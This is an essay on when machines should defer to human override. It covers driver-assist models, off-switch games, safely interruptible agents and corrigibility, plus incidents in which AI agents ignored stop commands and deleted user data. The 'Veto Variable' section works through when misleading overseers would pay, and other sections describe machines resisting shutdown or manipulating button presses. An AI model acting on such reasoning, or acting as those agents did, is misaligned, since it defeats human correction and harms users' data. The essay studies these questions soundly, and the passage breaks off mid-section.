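In their other case, a driver fails to brake for a car that is slowing sharply. For the same reason, automatic braking prevents more accidents than a warning, but braking for a danger that isn't there could cause a rear-end collision. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. The delay reduces the effectiveness of a warning more than that of automatic braking, because a warned driver still needs time to react.

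Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that safety sometimes requires the machine to take authority from the driver without being asked. Their ranking of the three kinds of help is almost true by definition, since multiplying by a third probability cannot make the result larger. The ranking may be less clear in practice. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) reported 13 collisions in 20 risky simulated lane changes without help, 1 with a warning and 3 when the car cancelled the driver's steering. The difference between 1 and 3 could easily be chance. The bigger limitation is that the formulas include the accidents each kind of help prevents but not the harm from wrongly blocking a safe action, such as an emergency swerve that may have been the only way to avoid a crash.

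### Adding the cost of each error

The following extension includes that penalty. It uses invented numbers for illustration and treats the driver's swerve as an intervention against the car's plan.

Let q be the share of interventions that are mistaken. Let d be the chance that the computer detects a real danger, P("U"|U), and f the chance of a false alarm, P("U"|S). Let b be the chance that a mistaken driver gives way to soft protection. C<sub>Y</sub> is the harm from a mistaken yielding and C<sub>R</sub> the harm from a mistaken refusal. Assume that the computer always detects the swerve, and that drivers who are right always push through soft protection. The average harm per intervention is then:

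Hard protection: q(1 − d)C<sub>Y</sub> + (1 − q)f C<sub>R</sub>

Soft protection: q(1 − d·b)C<sub>Y</sub>

Soft protection has no second term because it never stops a driver who is right. Subtracting one line from the other shows that hard protection does less harm when:

q/(1 − q) > f C<sub>R</sub> / [d(1 − b)C<sub>Y</sub>]

Suppose d is 95 percent, f is 2 percent, b is 70 percent and the two errors are equally harmful. The right-hand side is 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.30), or 0.070. Hard protection is therefore the better choice when q exceeds 0.070/1.070, which is about 6.6 percent, or one intervention in 15. If f is 20 percent, the right-hand side is 0.702 and the threshold rises to 0.702/1.702, or about 41 percent.

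The table shows what happens in 1,000 interventions if 100 are mistaken.

| False alarms | Protection | Mistaken yieldings | Mistaken refusals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Hard | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| 2% | Soft | 33.5 | 0 | 33.5 |
| 20% | Hard | 5 | 180 | 185 |
| 20% | Soft | 33.5 | 0 | 33.5 |

Equal harm is a fair assumption when the driver is swerving to avoid a crash. In an ordinary lane change, a mistaken refusal may delay the driver by only a few seconds. If a mistaken refusal does a tenth as much harm as mistakenly yielding, the threshold with 20 percent false alarms falls from 41 to 6.6 percent. The same sensors could therefore justify hard protection for routine lane changes and soft protection during emergency maneuvers.

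The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of the handover itself, such as the attention it demands. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) accounts for these and derives a range for how inclined a person should be to override a robot. It recommends alerts or easier overrides for people below the range. People consistently above it may be intervening too much.

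### Who should watch for failures?

Twelve years before the lane-change model, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. The designer calculates each option's expected value, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, and picks the option with the higher value.

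Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. A person misses 20 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of normal cases, while a machine's rate is 1 percent for both. In 100,000 cases, the person misses 20 failures and raises about 100 false alarms, which together do as much harm as 2,100 false alarms. The machine misses 1 failure and raises about 1,000 false alarms, for a total of 1,100, so the machine should prevail. If failures are ten times rarer, with the same error rates, the person's total falls to about 300 and the machine's only to about 1,010, so the person should prevail.

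This analysis assigns the job before anything happens, while Inagaki and Sheridan's later lane-change model begins with a driver and a computer that disagree. This analysis also includes costs explicitly and measures the human's errors directly, whereas the lane-change model represents the driver mainly through the chance of giving way.

Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out in *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation* that the 2000 analysis considered only how accurate the decisions were, not how fast. Inagaki had included time pressure in a model of an engine-failure alert during takeoff. In that model, the alert may be false, the pilot may misread it or hesitate, and both wrong and late decisions are penalized. Inagaki (2003) reports in *Adaptive Automation* that when the aircraft is far below V1, the takeoff decision speed, the pilot should decide whether to stop, but when it is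 almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation.

The model also showed that a pilot who keeps authority throughout needs a different display. An "Engine failure" message means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret it in a second or two. A display of "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step. In experiments, however, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority shifted to the computer.

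### Errors that come together

Multiplying the computer's two success rates is valid only if its errors are independent, and a persistent fault makes them dependent. Suppose a car's sensor is faulty on 1 percent of trips and reports danger every time on those trips, while on other trips its false-alarm rate is 1 percent. The average false-alarm rate is about 2 percent, as in the example above. Two checks in a row would both be wrong 0.04 percent of the time if the errors were independent, but with the fault both are wrong about 1 percent of the time. On a faulty trip, the car blocks every safe swerve. The frozen sensors on Lufthansa 1829 caused this kind of repeated error.

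Drivers also choose when to intervene, which makes the problem worse. A driver is more likely to grab the wheel when the car is braking for a shadow, and the sensor that mistook the shadow for an obstacle may misjudge the next lane too. A car with a false alarm rate of 2 percent in ordinary driving might have a rate of 20 percent during interventions. The designer needs the rate during interventions, but ordinary test driving provides little data on it.

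The human's errors can also overlap with the machine's, such as when fog hides a car from both the driver and the camera. *Systems with Human Monitors* models a person and a machine that monitor partly correlated, noisy signals. It found that the pair does not perform best when the machine's alarm threshold is set to what works best for the machine alone, as designers usually set it. A carmaker should therefore choose the alarm threshold and the type of protection together, since an alarm sensitive enough for a warning may be too sensitive to justify disconnecting the steering.

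### How well must a designer know q?

Designers rarely know what share of interventions are mistaken. Inagaki quotes Sheridan's complaint that the data for comparing people with machines depend on context and "are mostly unavailable". The drivers in JARI's braking test steered about as often toward an occupied lane as toward an empty one. If drivers on real roads did the same, the share of mistaken interventions would depend mostly on traffic, and would be much higher at rush hour than at night.

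The design also affects q. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis in which more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking back control. A value of q measured in one car may therefore be too low for a more automated one.

The chance that an intervention is right may change during a single task if one machine error makes another more likely. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines this for AI agents that write software. In one recorded session, an agent looked for a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found the file. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code containing that step. If such errors cluster, an intervention after the first error deserves more weight than one made when nothing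 has gone wrong.

A rough estimate of q is often enough, because the designer only needs to know whether q is above or below the threshold. Suppose q is somewhere between 20 and 60 percent. With 2 percent false alarms, hard protection is the better choice throughout that range. With 20 percent false alarms, the threshold falls within the range, so the calculation cannot show which choice is better. Better sensors reduce both the errors and the need to know q precisely.

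### What the driver knows and the sensors do not

A machine can be so reliable that the human's doubts should not change the decision. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control-room operator who is alerted that a milk container is empty and can either start cleaning it or walk over and check. An unnecessary check costs 750 shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The operator should therefore start cleaning if the chance that the container is empty exceeds 5,040/(5,040 + 750), or 87 percent. The alert is so accurate that the operator should always comply, even when they suspect it is false.

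The same work assigns the operator no responsibility for the outcome, since the alert alone determines what a sensible operator will do. This is a useful check on a design, because if a calculation implies that people should always obey the machine, it makes little sense to blame them for obeying it.

People add more when they have information the machine lacks. In signal detection theory, a number called d′ measures how well an observer can tell danger from safety. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the highest d′ that a human and a machine can achieve together as the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. If the driver's d′ is 1 and the computer's is 2, the limit is √5, or about 2.2. The driver adds at most about 12 percent to the computer's d′, and nothing if the computer already has all the driver's information.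 A driver who hears a siren, or who knows that a "van" is a reflection, may know something that no sensor on the car measures.

People may not use such knowledge well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that a person who correctly combines their own information with the AI's always improves on the AI alone. But people may treat overlapping information as independent and count the same evidence twice. In that case, a good enough AI does better alone, and if the overlap is severe, it does so as soon as it is better than the person. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* concludes that people usually give a decision aid too much or too little weight, and that person and aid should work as a team only if their abilities complement each other.

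The hardest objection is that nobody can estimate the rate of events nobody foresaw. Track tests cannot include a hazard the designers never imagined, so the measured f is probably too low. A designer can still use the formula to calculate how high f would have to be to change the decision. If q is 30 percent and the other numbers stay the same, hard protection remains better until false alarms exceed about 12 percent. Unforeseen hazards are therefore more likely to change the decision for a system that tested at 10 percent than for one that tested at 2 percent.

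### Drivers who change their behavior

The calculation assumes that drivers behave the same with the protection as without it, but the protection may change their behavior. Japanese regulators worried that drivers would stop paying attention if a car performed every safety action for them. Partly for that reason, carmakers there initially designed automatic braking to soften collisions rather than avoid them.

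Inagaki replied that overreliance is less of a worry with systems that act only in emergencies. Drivers rarely see them work, gain only a few seconds by relying on them, and could die if the system failed. This is convincing for emergency braking, but less so for a system that corrects a driver's lane changes every week, because drivers could easily learn to rely on it instead of looking.

In the earlier table, with 2 percent false alarms, hard protection caused 23 errors and soft protection 33.5. If drivers adapted to hard protection by making three times as many mistaken lane changes, and drivers under soft protection did not change, hard protection's advantage would almost disappear.

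Soft protection also depends on drivers giving way when they feel resistance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) describes the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people follow alerts less as false alarms become more common. It is therefore unrealistic to assume that 70 percent of mistaken drivers would still give way when a fifth of safe swerves trigger resistance. If only 40 percent did, the threshold would fall from 41 to 26 percent. False alarms make soft protection less effective against bad swerves, in addition to making hard protection refuse more good ones.

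### Insistence as evidence

A car with soft protection can use whether the driver gives way to update its estimate that the driver is mistaken. In the example, drivers who are right always push through, while only 30 percent of mistaken drivers do. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, gives the revised estimate. In the table, 10 percent of all interventions are mistaken.

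| Chance that the driver is mistaken | With 2% false alarms | With 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the computer judges the swerve | 10% | 10% |
| After it detects danger | 84% | 35% |
| After the driver pushes through the resistance | 61% | 14% |

When the sensors are accurate, a driver who insists is still more likely to be wrong than right, so the computer does less harm by refusing than by yielding if the two errors are equally bad. The same insistence is good evidence that the computer is wrong when the sensors are poor. The threshold for hard protection is the value of q at which an insistent driver is equally likely to be right or wrong.

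Other evidence can change the result. Suppose the sensors are accurate and a camera shows that the driver checked the next lane before pushing. If drivers who are right do this twice as often as drivers who are wrong, and the check is otherwise unrelated to how hard they push, the chance that the driver is wrong falls from 61 to 44 percent, and the car should yield.

Insistence is evidence that a person is right only if people who are right insist more often than people who are mistaken. People can persist in a mistake, as the copilot of Air France 447 did. If mistaken drivers pushed through as often as drivers who are right, hard protection would be the better choice whenever q exceeded about 2 percent in the case with accurate sensors.

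People may also insist because they misunderstand what the machine is doing. *MILE* (2025) trains robots from human interventions, using a model in which the decision to intervene depends partly on what the person expects the robot to do. Someone who sees a robot arm moving quickly toward a glass jar may grab the arm because they don't expect it to stop. In a car, a clear signal that the brakes are already on would prevent some mistaken pulls on the wheel, which would make the remaining pulls better evidence.

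Collecting this evidence takes time. In an ordinary lane change, the car usually has time to resist for half a second and see whether the driver persists. In the opening example, the car would cover 5 of the 14 meters left before the obstacle in that half second.

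## Why would an AI system let a fallible person stop it?

An AI system has reason to let a person stop it if the person may have information about the outcome that the system lacks. In cars and airliners, designers decide in advance whose command should prevail. But a more capable AI system makes its own plans, which could include disabling its off switch, since it cannot finish a task once it is turned off. Researchers have therefore asked what would lead such a system to defer, that is, to follow a person's decision even when its own estimate favors a different one. Some base deference on the system's uncertainty about what people want, while others look for ways to make it accept a stop no matter how unreliable it rates the person's judgment.

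### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a game between a person and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

The robot's action is worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to maximize the value to the person, but it has only probabilities for the possible values of U. The person knows U but cannot fully explain it to the robot.

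A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than U, which the robot would get by acting, and never less than 0, which it would get by switching itself off. Because this holds for every possible U, it also holds on average:

average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

Deferring to a rational person is therefore never worse than acting alone, even if the robot is very confident. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

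Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the system acts without waiting for a person, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If it waits, a rational person would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8.

The proof works only if the person's choice depends on U. If lightning were equally likely to trip the switch whatever U was, waiting could never be better than both acting and switching off. At Nagoya, the autopilot responded to the pilot's push on the column as if it carried no information about U.

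### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead only if the person judges it correctly, and a bad one goes ahead only if the person makes a mistake. Waiting is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4, the value of acting alone, when e is below 1/3, so it is still worth waiting for a person who is wrong a quarter of the time.

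*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalized this calculation to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. It models a fallible person as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences. The robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each of those cases.

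Keeping the last two numbers separate matters. In the example, a supervisor who never blocks a good action but misses half of the bad ones makes waiting worth 8 − 2, or 6. A nervous supervisor who catches every bad action but also blocks half of the good ones makes waiting worth only 4, no better than having no supervisor.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a person who errs less often when more is at stake. They found that the robot has more reason to wait for the person's decision when it is more uncertain about U, the value of its action to the person, and less reason when the person's choices are more random. They give a toddler riding alone in an automated car as an example of someone who should not have an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler could hardly recognize a fault in its driving.

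### When stopping has a cost

In the published game, switching the robot off does no harm because it has not started acting. The following extension covers stopping it mid-action, which may leave a task half done or a vehicle in the wrong place.

Suppose stopping costs 5. If the action is good, the person lets it finish with probability 1 − e, for +10, and otherwise stops it, for −5. If the action is bad, the person stops it with probability 1 − e, for −5, and otherwise lets it finish, for −20. Deferring is then worth:

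0.8 × [10(1 − e) − 5e] + 0.2 × [−5(1 − e) − 20e] = 7 − 15e

The limit on e falls from 1/3 to 1/5. It keeps falling as stopping becomes more expensive.

| Cost of stopping | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 − 12e | 33% of the time |
| 5 | 7 − 15e | 20% |
| 10 | 6 − 18e | 11% |
| 20 | 4 − 24e | Never better |

When the harm from stopping reaches 20, it equals the harm from finishing a bad action. Above 20, the action has passed its point of no return, and even a perfect supervisor would let it finish.

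The same limits apply if the person presses the switch without being asked. Suppose the person errs 25 percent of the time. They stop a good action in 20 percent of all cases (0.8 × 0.25) and a bad one in 15 percent (0.2 × 0.75). After a press, the action is still 57 percent likely to be good, and continuing is worth about −2.9 on average. The robot should obey if stopping is worth 0, but not if it is worth −5.

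As in the driver model, whether the system should yield can change even when the person's judgment does not. Designers can keep deference worthwhile by having the system ask before it starts, or by dividing the task into steps it can abandon with little loss.

### When does obedience cost value?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders from a person who sometimes gives a bad one. A blindly obedient robot follows every order. The robot could instead estimate the person's preferences from past orders and do whatever the estimate favors, even if that means disobeying the latest order.

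If a robot's model of a person is correct, a robot that makes the best use of the person's orders does at least as well on average as one that obeys blindly. The two do equally well only if the person is perfectly rational. In simulations, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes speed and battery use but not noise. An order to take the long way around a hospital at night would then look like a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models left out relevant factors disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

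Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to detect such a gap in its model. The robot obeys the first several orders, ten in their simulation, and checks each one separately to see whether any preferences would make it the best choice. A robot with an adequate model can nearly always find such preferences. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

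The advice suits a household robot better than a system in an emergency. Each simulated choice was independent of the others, so a bad order did not leave an action half finished. And when a person stops an unfamiliar system once, in a hurry, the system has only one order to learn from instead of a series.

### When each side knows different facts

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

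| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks permission but cannot say which code it has. A person with the old system refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A person with the new system agrees, because running it would be worth +2 on average, and the average result across the two systems is 1.

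The assistant does better if it runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. The person then knows from being asked which code it is, and the average rises to 7/4. The best policy therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant.

It is better for the assistant to say which code it has, so that the person can decide correctly every time, which by the same figures is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring to a rational person is among the best policies. Smaller improvements in what the person knows can lead the assistant to defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a person who knew the exact version got a better average result than one who knew only its first digit, but the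 best policy had the assistant ask less often.

These results assume a single decision and no downside to taking up the person's attention. In a real emergency, such as the one at Überlingen, there may be no time for a full explanation.

### A machine that is confident and wrong

The calculation above uses the machine's estimate of the chance that its action is good. The table shows how often the person can be wrong before the machine should stop deferring, with the same payoffs of +10 and −20.

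| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Limit if stopping is free | Limit if stopping costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 18% | 10% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 99% | 2% | 1% |

When the payoff for stopping is −5, blocking a good action and failing to stop a bad one each lose 15. The machine should then defer if the person's error rate is lower than the machine's estimate of its own. If the machine is 100 percent confident, it has reason to defer only to a person who never errs, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for the original game.

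A machine's confidence may be misplaced. Suppose a machine is 99 percent sure of actions that are good only 80 percent of the time, and its supervisor errs 10 percent of the time. If a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20 and a stop −5, the machine will ignore the supervisor and average 4, when deferring would have averaged 5.5. This is a serious objection to basing deference on uncertainty, because people most need an off switch when a machine is wrong and has not detected it.

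Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so making the machine as uncertain as possible is not a good solution. They also acknowledge that in their game the person is the only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, find out and then decide for itself.

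A machine may also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical machine whose designers told it to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would be willing to learn the answer from people. But it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt about its goal.

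*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) considers whether machines should sometimes refuse orders, but adds that machines can also be wrong, so operators should not accept every refusal. Operators therefore need a way to stop a machine whether or not it agrees.

### Human override as a cost

How strongly a confident machine would resist being stopped depends on what it would gain by resisting. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats possible human override as an expected loss separate from the machine's goal. For a machine that sees no benefit in being corrected, this expected loss is the chance of an override multiplied by the average loss if one happens. Almost any goal that takes time to achieve carries this expected loss, so a machine can gain from weakening human control without disliking people or valuing its own survival.

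Suppose a task is worth 100, and there is a 10 percent chance that people will intervene and destroy half of that value. The expected loss is 5. By misleading its overseers, the machine could cut the loss to 1, a gain of 4. Assume the attempt costs 0.5 and works half the time, and that overseers who detect it will certainly intervene, raising the loss from 5 to 50. If they detect 20 percent of attempts, a simplified version of Clark's formula gives:

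0.5 × 4 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 45 = −7.5

The machine does better to comply. If they detect only 2 percent, the result is +0.6, and misleading them pays.

Clark argues that giving the machine a benevolent goal does not remove this incentive. A machine that cares about everyone's welfare has a reason not to harm humanity, but few people oversee it. Clark assumes about 20,000 people at AI laboratories and regulators, out of 8.1 billion. If manipulating them harms only them, it barely reduces total welfare. The argument fails if welfare includes living under accountable government, because the manipulation would then harm everyone.

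The account is useful in practice because it shows what overseers can change. Clark describes the aim as keeping the human veto "cheap to pay and expensive to evade". But the account does not guarantee that a machine will defer. The incentive to do so may be too small to matter, and Clark says it is unsettled how many real systems meet the conditions.

A machine may be certain of its goal and still expect to make mistakes in pursuing it. If it expects people to catch some of those mistakes, it has a reason to keep them able to intervene. This narrows the objection about confident machines, because the incentive to resist arises when a machine is confident of both its goal and its competence, or doubts that people would catch its errors.

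### Learning to ignore interruptions

A machine can also learn to avoid being stopped without calculating anything about the person. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and an interruption usually reduces its reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If we ignore the time the robot spends walking out, these interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

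Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both score an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the system takes it, so a forced shutdown does not lower the score. Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually followed, even if it was forced, so the system learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action the system would have chosen without the interruption.

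Unlike the off-switch game, this works without any estimate of the person's judgment. But the system learns nothing from the interruption. That is fine when the person stops the robot only to keep it dry. If the person stopped it because it was carrying boxes through a crowd, it would go on valuing the same route. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly.

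Their guarantee also holds only in the long run. In their proofs, the system may ignore some presses of the button early in training so that it can explore, which is a drawback for an emergency stop, though the chance that it obeys rises toward certainty. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that policy-gradient methods, which developers now commonly use to train AI agents, are not safely interruptible without modification.

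### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues wanted a machine with no incentive to resist correction. They call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. Developers ask for some of the same behavior in their published rules for AI models, but Soares and colleagues looked for a mathematical goal that would produce it.

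A machine with a shutdown button should shut down when someone presses it, neither prevent nor cause a press, make sure that any system it builds also obeys the button, and otherwise do its normal job. Simply rewarding the machine for shutting down does not achieve this. If the reward is too small, the machine gains by protecting itself from the button, and if it is too large, the machine gains by getting someone to press it.

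A method called utility indifference sets the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the machine would expect from continuing. If it expects 100 from continuing, it gets 100 for shutting down, and the amount changes as that expectation changes. The machine then shuts down when someone presses the button, regardless of how confident it is in its plan or how reliable it estimates the person to be. It also has no incentive to use resources merely to make a press more or less likely. Because the button works as well for a toddler as for an engineer, designers have to either accept more mistaken shutdowns or control who can reach it.

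Soares and colleagues found two serious problems with the method. The machine has no reason to keep the button working. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it also will not accept even a tiny delay to make the machinery obey a stop command, because the compensation makes up for any loss when someone presses the button.

The other problem is that the machine can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if tails, for an average of 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The method values a plan by what the machine earns when the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, that happens only on heads, so the plan appears to be worth 10 instead of 5.

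In their view, penalizing manipulation would not solve the underlying problem, because the machine would still gain by finding a kind of manipulation that the penalties did not cover. They concluded in 2015 that no known method met all their requirements. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proposed, in work that Clark discusses, giving machines no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, so that they would have less to gain from delaying a shutdown.

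Even a machine that accepts every order to stop needs a definition of stopping. Soares and colleagues describe a machine halfway through constructing a building when someone presses a stop button. Immediately cutting off its control of the heavy machinery could endanger people nearby, but taking down the unfinished building would keep parts of the machine running for hours or days.

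## What happens when someone interrupts an AI agent in the middle of a task?

An AI agent that is already working usually finishes its current action before it reads a new message. The model then decides how to respond, and may or may not stop. Some agents also have a stop command that ends the run without waiting for the model to respond. A person in a hurry may not realize that typing "stop" can be different from using that command.

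### Where a stop message enters

An agent combines a language model with an ordinary program. Only the program can delete a file or send an email, so the model writes a request, known as a tool call, and the program carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes another request or gives a final answer, which ends the loop.

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps. OpenClaw's *Messages and delivery* explains that it runs the tool calls in the model's latest response, then adds any waiting messages to the conversation before calling the model again. If the response contains ten deletions that run in parallel and the user types "wait" during the first, all ten go ahead. If the calls run one after another, OpenClaw can skip those that haven't started.

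OpenClaw queues messages because two runs at once could interfere with each other's files. Users can change the default so that new messages wait until the run ends or each new message aborts it. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) announced in September that, on some connections, users could correct the work before the model had finished its response. This shortens the wait, but the model still has to act on the correction.

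A stop command acts on the program rather than the model. OpenClaw's list of *slash commands* includes "/stop", which aborts the current run. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the program is conventional software, so people can also stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. This matters partly because some models have resisted shutdown in tests. None of these measures can recall a request that has already reached another computer. If a mail server has accepted an order to delete 500 messages, it may well keep deleting them after the agent has stopped.

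### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

Yue was away from the computer and tried to stop the agent from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshot. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The deletions continued until she ran to the computer and stopped the agent. It had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*.

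Two things went wrong, and they need different remedies. First, the agent lost the instruction to ask before acting. Yue blamed compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. She had tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox, but her real one was big enough to trigger compaction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) adds that the agent may have gone back to doing what it had done with the toy inbox.

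Compaction explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after three short, recent commands to stop. The program probably treated those commands as ordinary messages, because only certain phrases triggered a stop. By default, earlier versions also held ordinary messages until the run ended, so the model may not have read hers in time.

Just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run. These match two of Yue's three commands, which suggests that the change was connected to the incident. A phrase ends the run only if it is the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" might still have gone to the model as an ordinary message.

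A longer memory would have helped with the first failure, but it is safer to have the program itself block deletions until the user approves them, because compaction can't erase a rule that isn't in the conversation. For the second failure, she needed a stop button on the phone that worked however she phrased her message.

Yue had at least three minutes to react, but at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, founder Jeremy Crane had nine seconds. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), published by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that Crane watched a coding agent delete the company's data and could not stop it. When he asked why, the agent quoted a standing rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. An agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but the written rule clearly didn't prevent the deletion. A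 stop button would probably not have helped either, since Crane would have had to notice the deletion, understand it and reach the button within nine seconds.

### How often do people interrupt?

People correct coding agents much more often after a turn than during it. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers had agreed to share. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted about 4.5 percent of turns and objected afterward in about 46 percent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which gives people little chance to interrupt, although the longest 0.1 percent lasted 55 minutes or more.

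Correcting an agent afterward works well if the work is easy to revise, as code usually is. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, some from the same dataset, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5 percent of them, the harm was lost effort and trust, not irreversible damage. That figure is rough because an AI model rated the severity, and its ratings matched the experts' in only 64 percent of a sample. Agents had broken an explicit instruction in 38 percent of the episodes, so losing or ignoring a constraint, as Yue's agent did, is common, though the results are usually milder.

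Experienced users interrupt AI agents more often. A summary of an Anthropic study, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, reports that users with about 10 sessions interrupt in 5 percent of turns, while experienced users do so in about 9 percent. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving each step rises from 20 percent to more than 40 percent. These trends are consistent, because users who no longer approve each step can't stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it.

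Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). This is compatible with the other result because the figure counts interventions per session and tracks a change over time, during which the models also improved.

When an agent asks for approval at every step, people can start approving out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* suggests this can happen with Claude Code, whose users approve 97 percent of its requests. Anthropic was arguing for auto mode as an alternative, and most of the requests were probably harmless, but a person who has clicked "yes" 50 times may well click it again for a deletion. Developers seem to want fewer, better-placed questions. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 percent watched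 the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and 65 percent wanted it to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

### How well do models respond?

Models vary widely in whether they obey a request to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents the harmless task of checking a server's disk space, memory and load. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to stop and report what it had done.

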